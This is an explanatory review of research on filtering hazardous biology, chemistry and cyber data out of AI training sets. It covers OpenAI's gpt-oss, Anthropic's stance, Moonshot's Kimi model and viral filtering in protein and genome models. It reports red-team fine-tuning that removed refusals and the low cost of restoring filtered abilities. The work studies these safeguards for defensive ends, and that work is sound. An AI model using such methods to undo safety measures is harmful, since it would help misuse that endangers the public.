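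Marosi and Antal, two researchers at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, tried to explain why a filtered model can fall further behind and yet catch up more easily. Most of their experiments used models of chess, where they could control exactly what the model learned. They left the moves that answer a check in the training games but, as in loss masking, took away the training signal for predicting them. As the models got better at the rest of chess, they fell further behind fully trained ones at answering checks. When the signal came back, the most advanced models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model of the same size needed. (The figure is 3% to 7.5% if it includes a short warm-up on other data.)

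At least part of the saving came from what the models had already learned about chess, and not from a general ability to learn faster. Marosi and Antal tested this by scrambling the correct answers into an arbitrary rule that was equally hard to learn from scratch. The same models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. They could already pick out good replies to a check, and mainly had to learn that a reply was required. Before the signal came back, a model put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. But where several legal replies existed, the one it rated most likely was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance.

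They found a similar pattern for the programming language Rust in a seven-billion-parameter model, the largest in any of these language-model scaling studies. Neither chess nor Rust is a close match for weapons knowledge. A model can learn a lot about how to answer a check from the rest of the game, and other programming languages resemble Rust, but the remaining text may contain little that would help a model infer the result of a particular virology experiment. Restoring that kind of knowledge would probably take more data.

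### How far the evidence reaches

The effect of labelling errors at scale is an open question. A filter that misses 1% of hazardous documents lets through ten times as many when the collection is ten times as large. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training text, which found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If hazardous documents that a filter misses by accident have the same effect, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could therefore reverse in very capable models, which might learn a subject from the few samples left in the data. They call for tests on models with more than seven billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also says it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive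 filtering.

The largest models in these studies are far below frontier size. At 20 tokens per parameter, Roland and colleagues' five-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, roughly an eighth of the standard estimate for one EleutherAI model. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵, or 12,000 times as many. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model per method at two and five billion parameters, so they can't tell how much those results would vary between runs. Nearly all the scaling results measure how well a model predicts text, and none measures whether a larger filtered model would be less useful to someone trying to build a weapon.

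## What developers report about filtering in models they have released

The experiments so far used research models, most of them small. Some companies say they have also filtered the training data of much larger models they have released, but they publish less about their methods. One of the better documented cases is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

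### What OpenAI removed from gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model whose weights it keeps private. OpenAI doesn't explain how the filters work, how many documents they removed or how many of those were harmless. It singles out only biosecurity and doesn't report how much text on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons the filters caught.

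*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's paper on its fine-tuning test, reports that the company also cut several biology-related pretraining datasets roughly in half. This is cruder than filtering out hazardous documents, because it reduces the amount of biology in general.

OpenAI does not report training an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, which it would have needed to measure the filters' effect. Cost is one likely reason. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so a second run would cost about $8.4 million at $4 per chip-hour, the rate Maiwald and colleagues use. The smaller model needed slightly more than a tenth of the computing, so an unfiltered copy would have cost roughly $900,000. That is less than the computing budget OpenAI assumed for an attacker, and OpenAI could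 have learned a good deal from the copy.

### OpenAI's own attack

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who has the skill and equipment to train gpt-oss further but can't build a similar model from scratch. They assumed this attacker could spend at least $1 million on computing, 20,000 times the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimated for one attack on the EleutherAI models.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the better attempts. It made one version of gpt-oss by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For the main biology test, the team combined this training with practice at using a web browser and answering specialist questions, some public and some written for OpenAI's own use. It also had o3, another OpenAI model, insert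 errors into laboratory protocols from the internet so that gpt-oss could practise finding them.

The training questions included the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, so a WMDP score for this version of the model would mean little and couldn't be used to compare the result with EleutherAI's. Wallace and colleagues used four other tests to compare the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

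| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
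| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline only on the first test, where the released version had scored zero because it refused to answer. So filtering had not removed gpt-oss's practical ability to answer questions on the subject, at least when it could also search the web. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser. Their results don't show how much of the model's performance came from training and how much from web searches.

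They also didn't train the model on the documents the filters had removed, and they acknowledge that this or other additional pretraining might have raised the scores further. O'Brien and colleagues had run this kind of attack on their own models. Without it, OpenAI's experiment can't show how tamper-resistant the gpt-oss filter is, but it estimates how dangerous this filtered model could become under one strong attack.

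OpenAI concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It also judged that gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open-weight models. The other open-weight models were not fine-tuned this way, so the test probably overstates any lead gpt-oss had over them. But Wallace and colleagues warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

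### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do; the nonprofit SecureBio, which works on risks from biotechnology; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received unpublished details of the training data and tests and an early draft of the paper, and they could question its authors for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked most urgent.

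Some of these changes made the test more convincing. OpenAI added training data on debugging protocols, replaced an outdated virology test, and introduced a new protocol test whose answers the model could not have seen online. It rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, saying this would leave a major gap. It also rejected a suggestion to run more elaborate software around the model in every test.

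SecureBio also tested the fine-tuned gpt-oss. On four of SecureBio's benchmarks, the model scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. According to OpenAI's summary of a wider set of SecureBio's tests, which included manual probing by experts, the model was below o3 in reliability and depth.

The review covered the attack on the finished model. None of the recommendations OpenAI describes concerns the pretraining filter, and its account gives no sign that the reviewers examined the filter or the documents it removed. Their involvement is good evidence that OpenAI took the attack seriously, but not of how well the filter worked.

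### Half as much biology

Wallace and colleagues looked for an effect of what they call filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model. The two performed similarly on general tests, but OpenAI had halved the biology data for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini, so the team expected o4-mini to do better on biology. After they trained o4-mini not to refuse, as they had gpt-oss, the two models did about equally well on biology too. They concluded that filtering had brought no "easy wins", and added that attackers might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology.

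Kyle O'Brien, the first author of the EleutherAI and UK AISI paper, wrote at the time that he found it difficult to reconcile this negative result with the positive ones from his team and Anthropic. One likely explanation is that OpenAI tested something else. The only difference in training data that Wallace and colleagues describe is the halving, and they don't say whether o4-mini was trained with the CBRN filters. If it was, the comparison doesn't measure the effect of those filters.

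Halving a subject should also have much less effect than removing it, because a fact that appears in a hundred documents will still appear in about fifty. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's loss on a subject (its average prediction error) falls with the number D of training tokens on that subject according to

L ∝ D^(−0.1).

Halving D would then multiply the loss by 2^0.1, an increase of about 7%. EleutherAI's blocklist caught 98% of the documents in its test set that contained proxy knowledge. Removing that share of the tokens would cut D fiftyfold and multiply the loss by 50^0.1, an increase of about 48%. The true exponent is unknown, but one would expect halving D to have a small effect even if thorough filtering worked well.

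The two models also differ in ways other than their biology data, so o4-mini might be slightly weaker at biology for an unrelated reason, which would hide a benefit from the halving. The result is a reason to doubt that halving the biology text makes a model safer, but it provides little evidence about the effect of removing selected documents.

### Filtering as part of the case for release

A more recent open-weight release comes with a direct comparison, though for cyberattacks, not CBRN weapons. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model in the three-trillion-parameter class, and plans to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot linked the removal to its decision to publish, saying it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute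 frontier of cyber capability".

The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. It therefore failed twice as often, but it still did better than the company's previous model, so an attacker would gain from switching to it. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores. O'Brien called the reduction weak and complained that the headlines about it missed this.

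The News' *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot filtered the data for midtraining, a later stage with more specialist text, and the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. If Moonshot didn't also filter the main pretraining data, the model could have learned a lot about hacking before the filtering began. Rathi and Radford's medical filter was much less effective when it started partway through training.

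| Model | What the developer removed | Stage | Measured effect | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | CBRN text, especially on biosecurity | Pretraining | None reported | None |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | About half of several biology datasets | Pretraining | No clear effect | o4-mini, which differs in other ways |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Cyber-related data | Midtraining and reinforcement learning | 90.5% reduced to 81.0% on an internal test | A similar version without the measures |

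The Moonshot comparison can't isolate the effect of data filtering either, because the unfiltered version also kept the hacking tasks in its reinforcement learning. Practice at those tasks may matter more for finding vulnerabilities than any text in the model's training data. Moonshot's reported figures don't include results from a fine-tuning attack, which is the main test for a model that anyone will be able to modify.

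Maiwald and colleagues call pretraining filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight models. They cite the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples of its wide use in production, but don't specify which dangerous subjects those companies filtered or how much difference the filtering made. They also report that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and that the developers of ESM3-open, a model trained on proteins, left out a large set of viral proteins.

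Developers filter training text for several unrelated reasons, such as removing abusive language, personal information, duplicates and badly written pages. This does little to keep a model from learning about weapons. A filter for toxic language will let a virology paper through, and a filter for quality may favour it. A developer's statement that it removed "harmful" or "unsafe" data is therefore not evidence of CBRN filtering unless the developer specifies that the data was about CBRN.

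Even when a developer names the subject it filtered out, outsiders usually learn little about how well the filtering worked. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says, in a passage leading up to the institute's work on filtering, that the evaluation and effectiveness of certain measures "are not publicly known". This is true of the gpt-oss filter, which OpenAI describes only briefly.

### Why Anthropic preferred other safeguards

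In early 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had not settled on filtering as its protection against chemical and biological weapons. He used "we" when writing about the company's work, but gave no figures and did not describe the experiments.

Wei said filtering was attractive because, if a model doesn't know how to make a weapon, it matters much less whether someone jailbreaks it or steals its weights. But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly related to such weapons had a fairly small effect on what its models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. He thought more research could have improved the results, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. He wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth that loss.

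He also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools and depend less on what they remember. He wrote that Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data" too, but that it "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". He may have meant training examples that teach a model to do research, or the material a model finds while doing it. In either case, he was judging filtering by whether it gives enough protection, which is a stricter standard than whether it lowers a test score.

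This surprised some readers, because Chen and colleagues had reported encouraging results from the same company only months earlier. But the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The 33% reduction in their experiment was a drop of 2.9 percentage points, which one could fairly call small. They were also testing whether a filter could reduce hazardous knowledge without harming other abilities, while Wei was asking whether the company could depend on filtering.

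Another participant in the discussion that followed claimed that Anthropic had already filtered out some CBRN text for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model. The aim was supposedly to keep the model below the danger level at which the company's rules require stronger protections, but the tests could not clearly establish that it was below that level. The participant gave no source, so this is weaker evidence than Wei's statement.

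Anthropic relies instead on input and output classifiers, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Wei argued that these give strong protection and that the company can quickly update them when someone finds a new jailbreak. Changing the data filter requires retraining the model. This is a good argument for a company that runs its models on its own computers, but it doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose users can leave the classifiers out.

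Wei thought filtering might still be worthwhile for subjects with little legitimate use, or for papers on how developers try to control AI systems.

### Inferring or looking up what the filter removed

Wei's point about tools is one of two arguments that filtering will matter less as models improve. The other is that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from what remains. For example, someone might avoid the word "bomb" and ask for a compact device that releases a lot of energy very quickly, and a model that knows enough physics and chemistry might design one. Preventing this would mean removing general science or weakening the model's ability to reason, and either would make the model far less useful for ordinary tasks.

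This argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. A model can work out more from general principles in explosives chemistry than in virology, where many important facts are the results of particular experiments. Supporters of the argument point out that people discovered those facts without being told them, but those people had laboratories. A model with only text can propose several plausible answers but cannot test which is correct.

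The scaling studies offer some evidence against the argument that a capable model could infer the filtered knowledge from the remaining data. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones, when they should have narrowed the gap if inference were easy. But the researchers did not test the case the argument is about, a capable reasoning model with hours to work on a problem. The chess experiments show that some inference is possible when the remaining data is closely related to what was removed.

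The more immediate problem is that a model can look up what was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that their filtered models could answer questions using a passage in the prompt, and OpenAI found that browsing substantially improved its models' results on biology tests. One reader argued that even a perfect filter would leave the knowledge within reach of a model that can search, so the developer would need some other way to stop misuse, such as monitoring the model or training it not to help. In that case, the reader said, the filter would be unnecessary.

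The last step of the argument is too strong, because monitoring and refusals sometimes fail, and a model that lacks the knowledge may then do less harm. Search also leaves traces that a provider or a website can notice, and it doesn't reach unpublished material. But the argument shows why a company with good monitoring might not consider filtering worth the loss of scientific usefulness. A developer that releases its weights can't monitor users, and has fewer alternatives to filtering.

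### O'Brien's reply

O'Brien replied to Wei, speaking for himself and not for EleutherAI or UK AISI. He welcomed the account but thought people should see more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction.

He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple word list or a multi-stage pipeline to filter its data, and how much knowledge of neighbouring subjects its models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. He also asked whether it had tried to repair that loss by fine-tuning the models on more safe text or by replacing the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. He said that in his own team's work, replacing the flagged documents with more general biology had prevented most of the loss.

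He also asked what Anthropic had measured. Exam questions like those in WMDP might give different results from tests in which a model carries out a long task with tools. And he asked whether the company had run the experiments Wei alluded to or had extrapolated from simpler ones. The exchange contains no answer to any of these questions. Without answers, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic reached a limit of filtering itself or only of the filters it tried.

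O'Brien agreed that a simple filter will have trouble separating dangerous biology from useful biology. To keep the useful material available to scientists, he suggested making two models. A company could train one on filtered data for the great majority of users, then train a copy further on the removed material and give access only to registered users such as biologists. Filtered knowledge is easy to restore, which makes filtering weaker against attackers but would help here. It is not yet known whether the copy would be as good at biology as a model trained on all the data from the start.

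By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become more doubtful about filtering for open-weight models. He worried that companies were treating it as a robust solution, although attackers can still fine-tune a filtered model or give it the missing information in the prompt. When a commenter objected that companies which use filtering as marketing tend to release poor models anyway, O'Brien cited Kimi K3.1 Pro as too capable to dismiss. He also thought his 2025 paper might have been too optimistic, because it focused on what filtering could do rather than on how an attacker would get around it.

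In particular, he withdrew the paper's argument that a model adds little when a search tool can find the hazardous information. He now thinks this argument applied to the chatbots of mid-2025 but not to later systems, which carry out long tasks on their own. As an example, he said that he knows how to program but still gets a great deal of help from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock. By the same reasoning, an attacker who could find and understand every relevant paper might still benefit from a model that reads them all and plans the work.

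He concluded that open-weight developers need a way to stop a model from reasoning about a forbidden subject, even when someone supplies the information and even after fine-tuning. He believes that no existing technique can do this at any scale, and that these developers have spent too little on the scientific problem of finding one that can.

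## Filtering viral data out of protein and genome models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for open-weight models trained on protein or DNA sequences. Researchers use these models in biology and drug development, and the worry is that someone could use one to design a more dangerous virus. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) call the removal of sensitive sequences "the de facto mitigation of choice". The evidence that filtering resists fine-tuning appears weaker for these models than for language models, but part of the difference comes from how researchers measured that resistance.

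### What a sequence model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. In pretraining, a protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in millions of these strings. Evolution has mostly eliminated proteins that don't work, so by learning which letters tend to go together, the model also learns something about how proteins fold and which changes leave them working. A genome model learns from DNA in much the same way, usually by predicting the next letter. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the genome model Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life.

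The rules behind these patterns are mostly too complicated to program by hand, so the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) forecasts that biological AI tools will still need large datasets. This makes the choice of data an obvious place for a safeguard.

Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, but kept those that infect bacteria. ESM3-open's developers removed protein sequences unique to viruses, along with anything from a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. Black and colleagues note that the developers also stopped ESM3-open from following prompts about viruses and toxins. Both models did worse on viral tasks as a result, but their developers' tests didn't show how easily someone could restore the lost ability.

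### Four filters of different widths

Maiwald and colleagues, a group from UK AISI, SecureBio, Oxford and other institutions, published the most thorough study of this question in October 2026. They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one model on unfiltered data for comparison and several on filtered data. Every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, each essentially one amino acid.

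A text filter has to guess from the wording whether a document is hazardous. Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so this team could simply look it up. The four filters are nested, and each one removes everything that the narrower ones remove:

| What the filter removes | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
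| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins of virus families that infect eukaryotes | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins of virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Non-viral proteins make up more than four-fifths of what the widest filter removes. Each resembles a viral protein closely enough that a model could learn about the viral one from it.

### Three tests of what the models know about viruses

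The simplest test uses the models' training task. The software hides one amino acid at a time and measures the probability p the model gives to the correct one. As with text, the loss is the average of −log p, so a lower loss means better predictions.

The second test concerns mutations. To score a change from amino acid a to amino acid b, the software hides that position and calculates

score = log p(b) − log p(a).

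A strongly negative score means the mutant is implausible under the model, and such proteins often work badly. Maiwald and colleagues compared the scores with 217 laboratory experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins, that had measured how well many mutants function. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores put the mutants in the same order as the experiment and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. This is the test closest to misuse, because someone trying to alter a virus would want to know which changes the virus could survive.

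The third test concerns protein shape. Amino acids far apart on the chain can touch once the protein folds. The team fitted a simple statistical readout to each model's internal activity to predict which distant pairs touch. For a protein L amino acids long, they measured the share of the L most confident predictions that were correct.

### Larger models lost more

Each figure below is the difference in results on viral proteins between a model trained with all viral proteins filtered out and an unfiltered model of the same size.

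| Parameters | Rise in prediction loss | Change in mutation correlation | Change in contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | No material drop |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | No material drop |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | −1.6 points |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | −1.7 points |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | −2.8 points |

A rise of 0.173 in the loss means the model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability, since e^(−0.173) ≈ 0.84. A drop of 2.8 points in contact precision is about eight fewer correct predictions for a protein of 300 amino acids. The mutation result is the most substantial. On a subset of 18 viral experiments, the average correlation fell by nearly half, from an already modest level of about 0.26 in the unfiltered 3-billion-parameter model to 0.14 in the one with the widest filter.

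Filtering barely changed performance on non-viral proteins. The filtered model's loss stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's at every size, and contact prediction improved by 0.6 to 0.7 points in the two largest models. Growing from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered model's mutation predictions 99% as much as the unfiltered model's on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 60%. Filtered models therefore fall further behind on viral proteins as they get larger, which agrees with the scaling results for text.

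The narrowest filter had much of the widest filter's effect. In the 650-million-parameter model, it raised the viral loss by 0.102, compared with 0.161 for the widest filter, which removes 42 times as many sequences. The additional effect of wider filtering grew with model size. The team did not train a 3-billion-parameter model with either of the two narrower filters, so their effect at that size is unknown.

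### One family of viruses

The effects vary widely between virus families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, account for about 77.5% of the rise in prediction loss at 3 billion parameters. They also account for slightly more than half of the overall drop in the mutation results (0.066 of 0.124), with an average drop of 0.342 over six of the 31 experiments. The flaviviruses show the next largest drop, 0.294, but on only three experiments, too few to be sure of the direction. The average drop on the remaining 22 experiments is about 0.04. For the family that includes influenza, the drop is 0.018, close to zero.

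Maiwald and colleagues suggest that filtering hurt performance on retroviruses so much because the unfiltered models predict them better than any other viral family, and a filter can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned. Across families, performance tended to fall most where the unfiltered model had predicted best.

This makes it harder to say what the filter achieved for security. The filter mostly worsened performance on human-infecting viruses that are not on the official control lists for dangerous pathogens. For listed pathogens other than influenza A, the 650-million-parameter model's loss rose by only 0.070. Filtering might have a larger effect on a stronger model that would otherwise perform well on those pathogens, but this experiment can't show that.

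In the two largest models, filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect viral fitness more than predictions of how they affect stability. Fitness here means how well the virus or protein performs its function. The difference may arise because stability depends on chemistry that all proteins share, which a model can still learn from bacterial and mammalian data when viral data is filtered out.

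### Selective but not durable

When the team fine-tuned the filtered models on viral sequences, average performance recovered at every model size. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model's prediction loss was the most expensive case, taking 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring the average mutation correlation took less time. The recovered model was slightly worse on non-viral proteins than before, but an attacker would hardly notice the difference. Maiwald and colleagues therefore consider filtering effective at suppressing a chosen ability but not a robust safeguard by itself.

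After fine-tuning, the filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered model on a few experiments, by as much as 0.136. But when the researchers trained both models further on laboratory measurements, their scores on viral proteins ended up within 0.001 of each other, so the recovery went beyond a superficial improvement in one score.

Further training restored some of the filtered model's lost ability to predict the effects of viral mutations, even though the training data was non-viral. Its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model improved too, so a gap of 0.091 remained. The filtered language models, by contrast, had not improved after fine-tuning on Wikipedia. One likely reason is that the extra training taught the protein models to predict the effects of mutations, a skill that largely carries over from one kind of protein to another.

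### Where the scaling results disagree

Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to catch up. Maiwald and colleagues report the opposite for prediction loss. Larger models improved faster per step of fine-tuning, as the team had expected, but not by enough to make up for the larger gap they had to close.

The two studies scaled up differently, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a fixed amount of fine-tuning would shrink relative to pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same 315 billion tokens, which is about 39,000 per parameter for the smallest model and 105 for the largest.

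The increase is also less certain for the largest model than the summary suggests. Based on the published compute figures, recovery took roughly 0.1% of the pretraining tokens at 150 million parameters, 0.3% at 650 million, and between 0.25% and 0.42% at 3 billion. The range for the 3-billion-parameter model is wide because the team tested it at only four points during fine-tuning, and it includes the 650-million figure. The increase from 150 million to 650 million is clear. These figures are for a group of viruses that mostly infect bacteria or are unclassified. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovery on human-infecting viruses took far fewer tokens. Each model had only one training run, so chance differences between runs add further uncertainty.

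The trend is clearer in computing cost, because each token also costs more in a larger model. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models. It would have to rise a long way to do so. If it grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the cost for a 40-billion-parameter protein model, the size of the largest Evo 2, would be about $600 to $1,100.

### Earlier tests on Evo 2

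Two groups had already tried to undo Evo 2's filter in 2025, both using the seven-billion-parameter version. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, which tests how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and virulence. In some cases, less than an hour of fine-tuning on one chip made the model as good at predicting a virus it had not seen as at predicting harmless DNA from its own training data. This worked when the fine-tuning data came from closely related species. Data from more distant groups within the same family helped much less, and in one case had no significant effect.

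Longer fine-tuning raised the average correlation between Evo 2's mutation predictions and experimental results from 0.034 to 0.164. Wei and colleagues also found that a simple readout of the original model's internal activations could predict mutation effects about as well as an unfiltered protein model did. They took this as a sign that the original model already had some dual-use knowledge. They may be right, but they had to train the readout on measurements from viral proteins, so its predictions drew on those measurements as well as on what Evo 2 had learned. General knowledge of proteins might also be enough to produce a correlation of that size.

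In a later article, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, some of the same researchers (Wei, Siegel and Henderson) describe a correlation of around 0.2 as far too low for reliable malicious use. They add that they tested virulence for only one type of influenza, so the result may not hold for other viruses.

Black and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on about a hundred genomes of human-infecting viruses and, as a control, a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria. The first copy's perplexity (lower is better) fell from 3.84 to 2.16 on the genomes used for fine-tuning, but only from 3.83 to 3.55 on viruses held back for testing. The control scored 3.73 on the held-back viruses, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. Much of the first copy's improvement was therefore specific to the genomes it was trained on.

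They also tested whether the model could identify mutations that help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, the original model did no better than chance, and an existing program built for the task scored 0.8. An attacker interested only in this task would do better with the specialised program than with the fine-tuned Evo 2. However, the team had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once, which may have lowered its score. One general model could also serve for many tasks.

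Neither Wei and colleagues nor Black and colleagues had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Wei and colleagues used ESM-2 as their benchmark, but it differs from Evo 2 in design and size and is trained on proteins rather than DNA. Black and colleagues compared versions of the filtered model with one another. Both groups could show that fine-tuning improved the model's performance on viruses, but not how much capability the filter had removed or at what point an attacker had recovered all of it. Maiwald and colleagues trained the models needed for such a comparison, but only for ESM-2, so it is still unknown how much the filter weakened Evo 2.

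### Why the language models seem to have done better

Maiwald and colleagues call a filter that costs $47 to $79 to undo "not durable", while O'Brien and colleagues call theirs tamper-resistant, although undoing it may cost only about $50. Judged by cost, the protein filter was no weaker. The two teams reached different verdicts because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with defences added after training, while Maiwald and colleagues asked whether an attacker could afford the fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues did not test an unlearning method on their protein models, so filtering might be the best available safeguard for those models too.

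The two studies also defined recovery differently. Maiwald and colleagues considered the filtered model recovered when its average first reached the level of an unfiltered model with no extra training. O'Brien and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and then measured the remaining gap between the models. Prediction loss also falls when a model learns the general statistics of viral proteins, not just particular facts of the kind that WMDP-Bio tests.

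Two other differences, in model size and training length, probably make the protein filter look weaker than it is. The largest protein model has less than half as many parameters as the EleutherAI models. Larger models took more training to restore, so a protein model of equal size would probably have needed more too. Maiwald and colleagues also trained for only 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models was still growing when they stopped.

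The availability of data is a more serious problem for the protein filter. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, and the species labels that make the filter easy to build also make the removed data easy to identify. An attacker would therefore have less trouble collecting these sequences than the right virology papers, although the $47 to $79 figure excludes the work of finding and preparing them.

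A viral protein also differs from the result of a particular virology experiment in that it usually has relatives. The tests on related species suggest that a model that has seen those relatives can make a fair guess at the protein itself. Some newer protein models also look up related sequences while they work, like a language model with a search tool. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may do less to limit these models, which they did not test.

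### Controlling access to new data

If an attacker needs the missing data to restore a filtered model, governments could try to control that data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in February 2026, makes a proposal of this kind. Several of its authors had also worked on the Evo 2 fine-tuning study. They want to keep most biological data open and restrict only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author, told Axios that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

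Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), an overlapping group, set out the details in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which sorts data into five levels. The lowest covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. The next covers the sequences and structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The upper levels cover data that link a virus's genetic make-up to what it does, such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity, and the top level covers variants more dangerous than those found in nature.

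For the most sensitive levels, approved researchers would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. Anyone who trained a model there on high-hazard data could not take the weights away. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls could make open-weight releases easier to justify, because an attacker would have no suitable data for fine-tuning the model.

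The ESM-2 study gives this idea some support. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mainly at those families and stayed about as good at the others, so a model apparently needs data from a family to become good at it. But the Evo 2 results suggest that a restriction would have to cover a whole group of related viruses, because a model can make up for one missing species with data from related species.

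The proposal applies to newly created data, but the sequences that restored the models in all three studies are already public and can't be recalled from everyone who has a copy. The proposal could still protect future measurements of what particular mutations do, which would be useful if those measurements turn out to matter more than the sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that they do, because a virus's behaviour is hard to predict from its genome alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict viral fitness using only sequences, and that their scheme would need revision if larger models could generalise well enough from such data.

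Restricting viral data also conflicts with public health. Models trained on the data can help with vaccine design, and researchers need new data most urgently during an outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The data on that pathogen would then be public, and restoring the restrictions later would not remove copies people had already made.

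## Who did which part of the work

UK AISI took part in the 2025 language-model experiments and the 2026 protein-model study, but with different people and partners. Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own experiments. The closest partnership was between EleutherAI and UK AISI in 2025.

### EleutherAI and UK AISI

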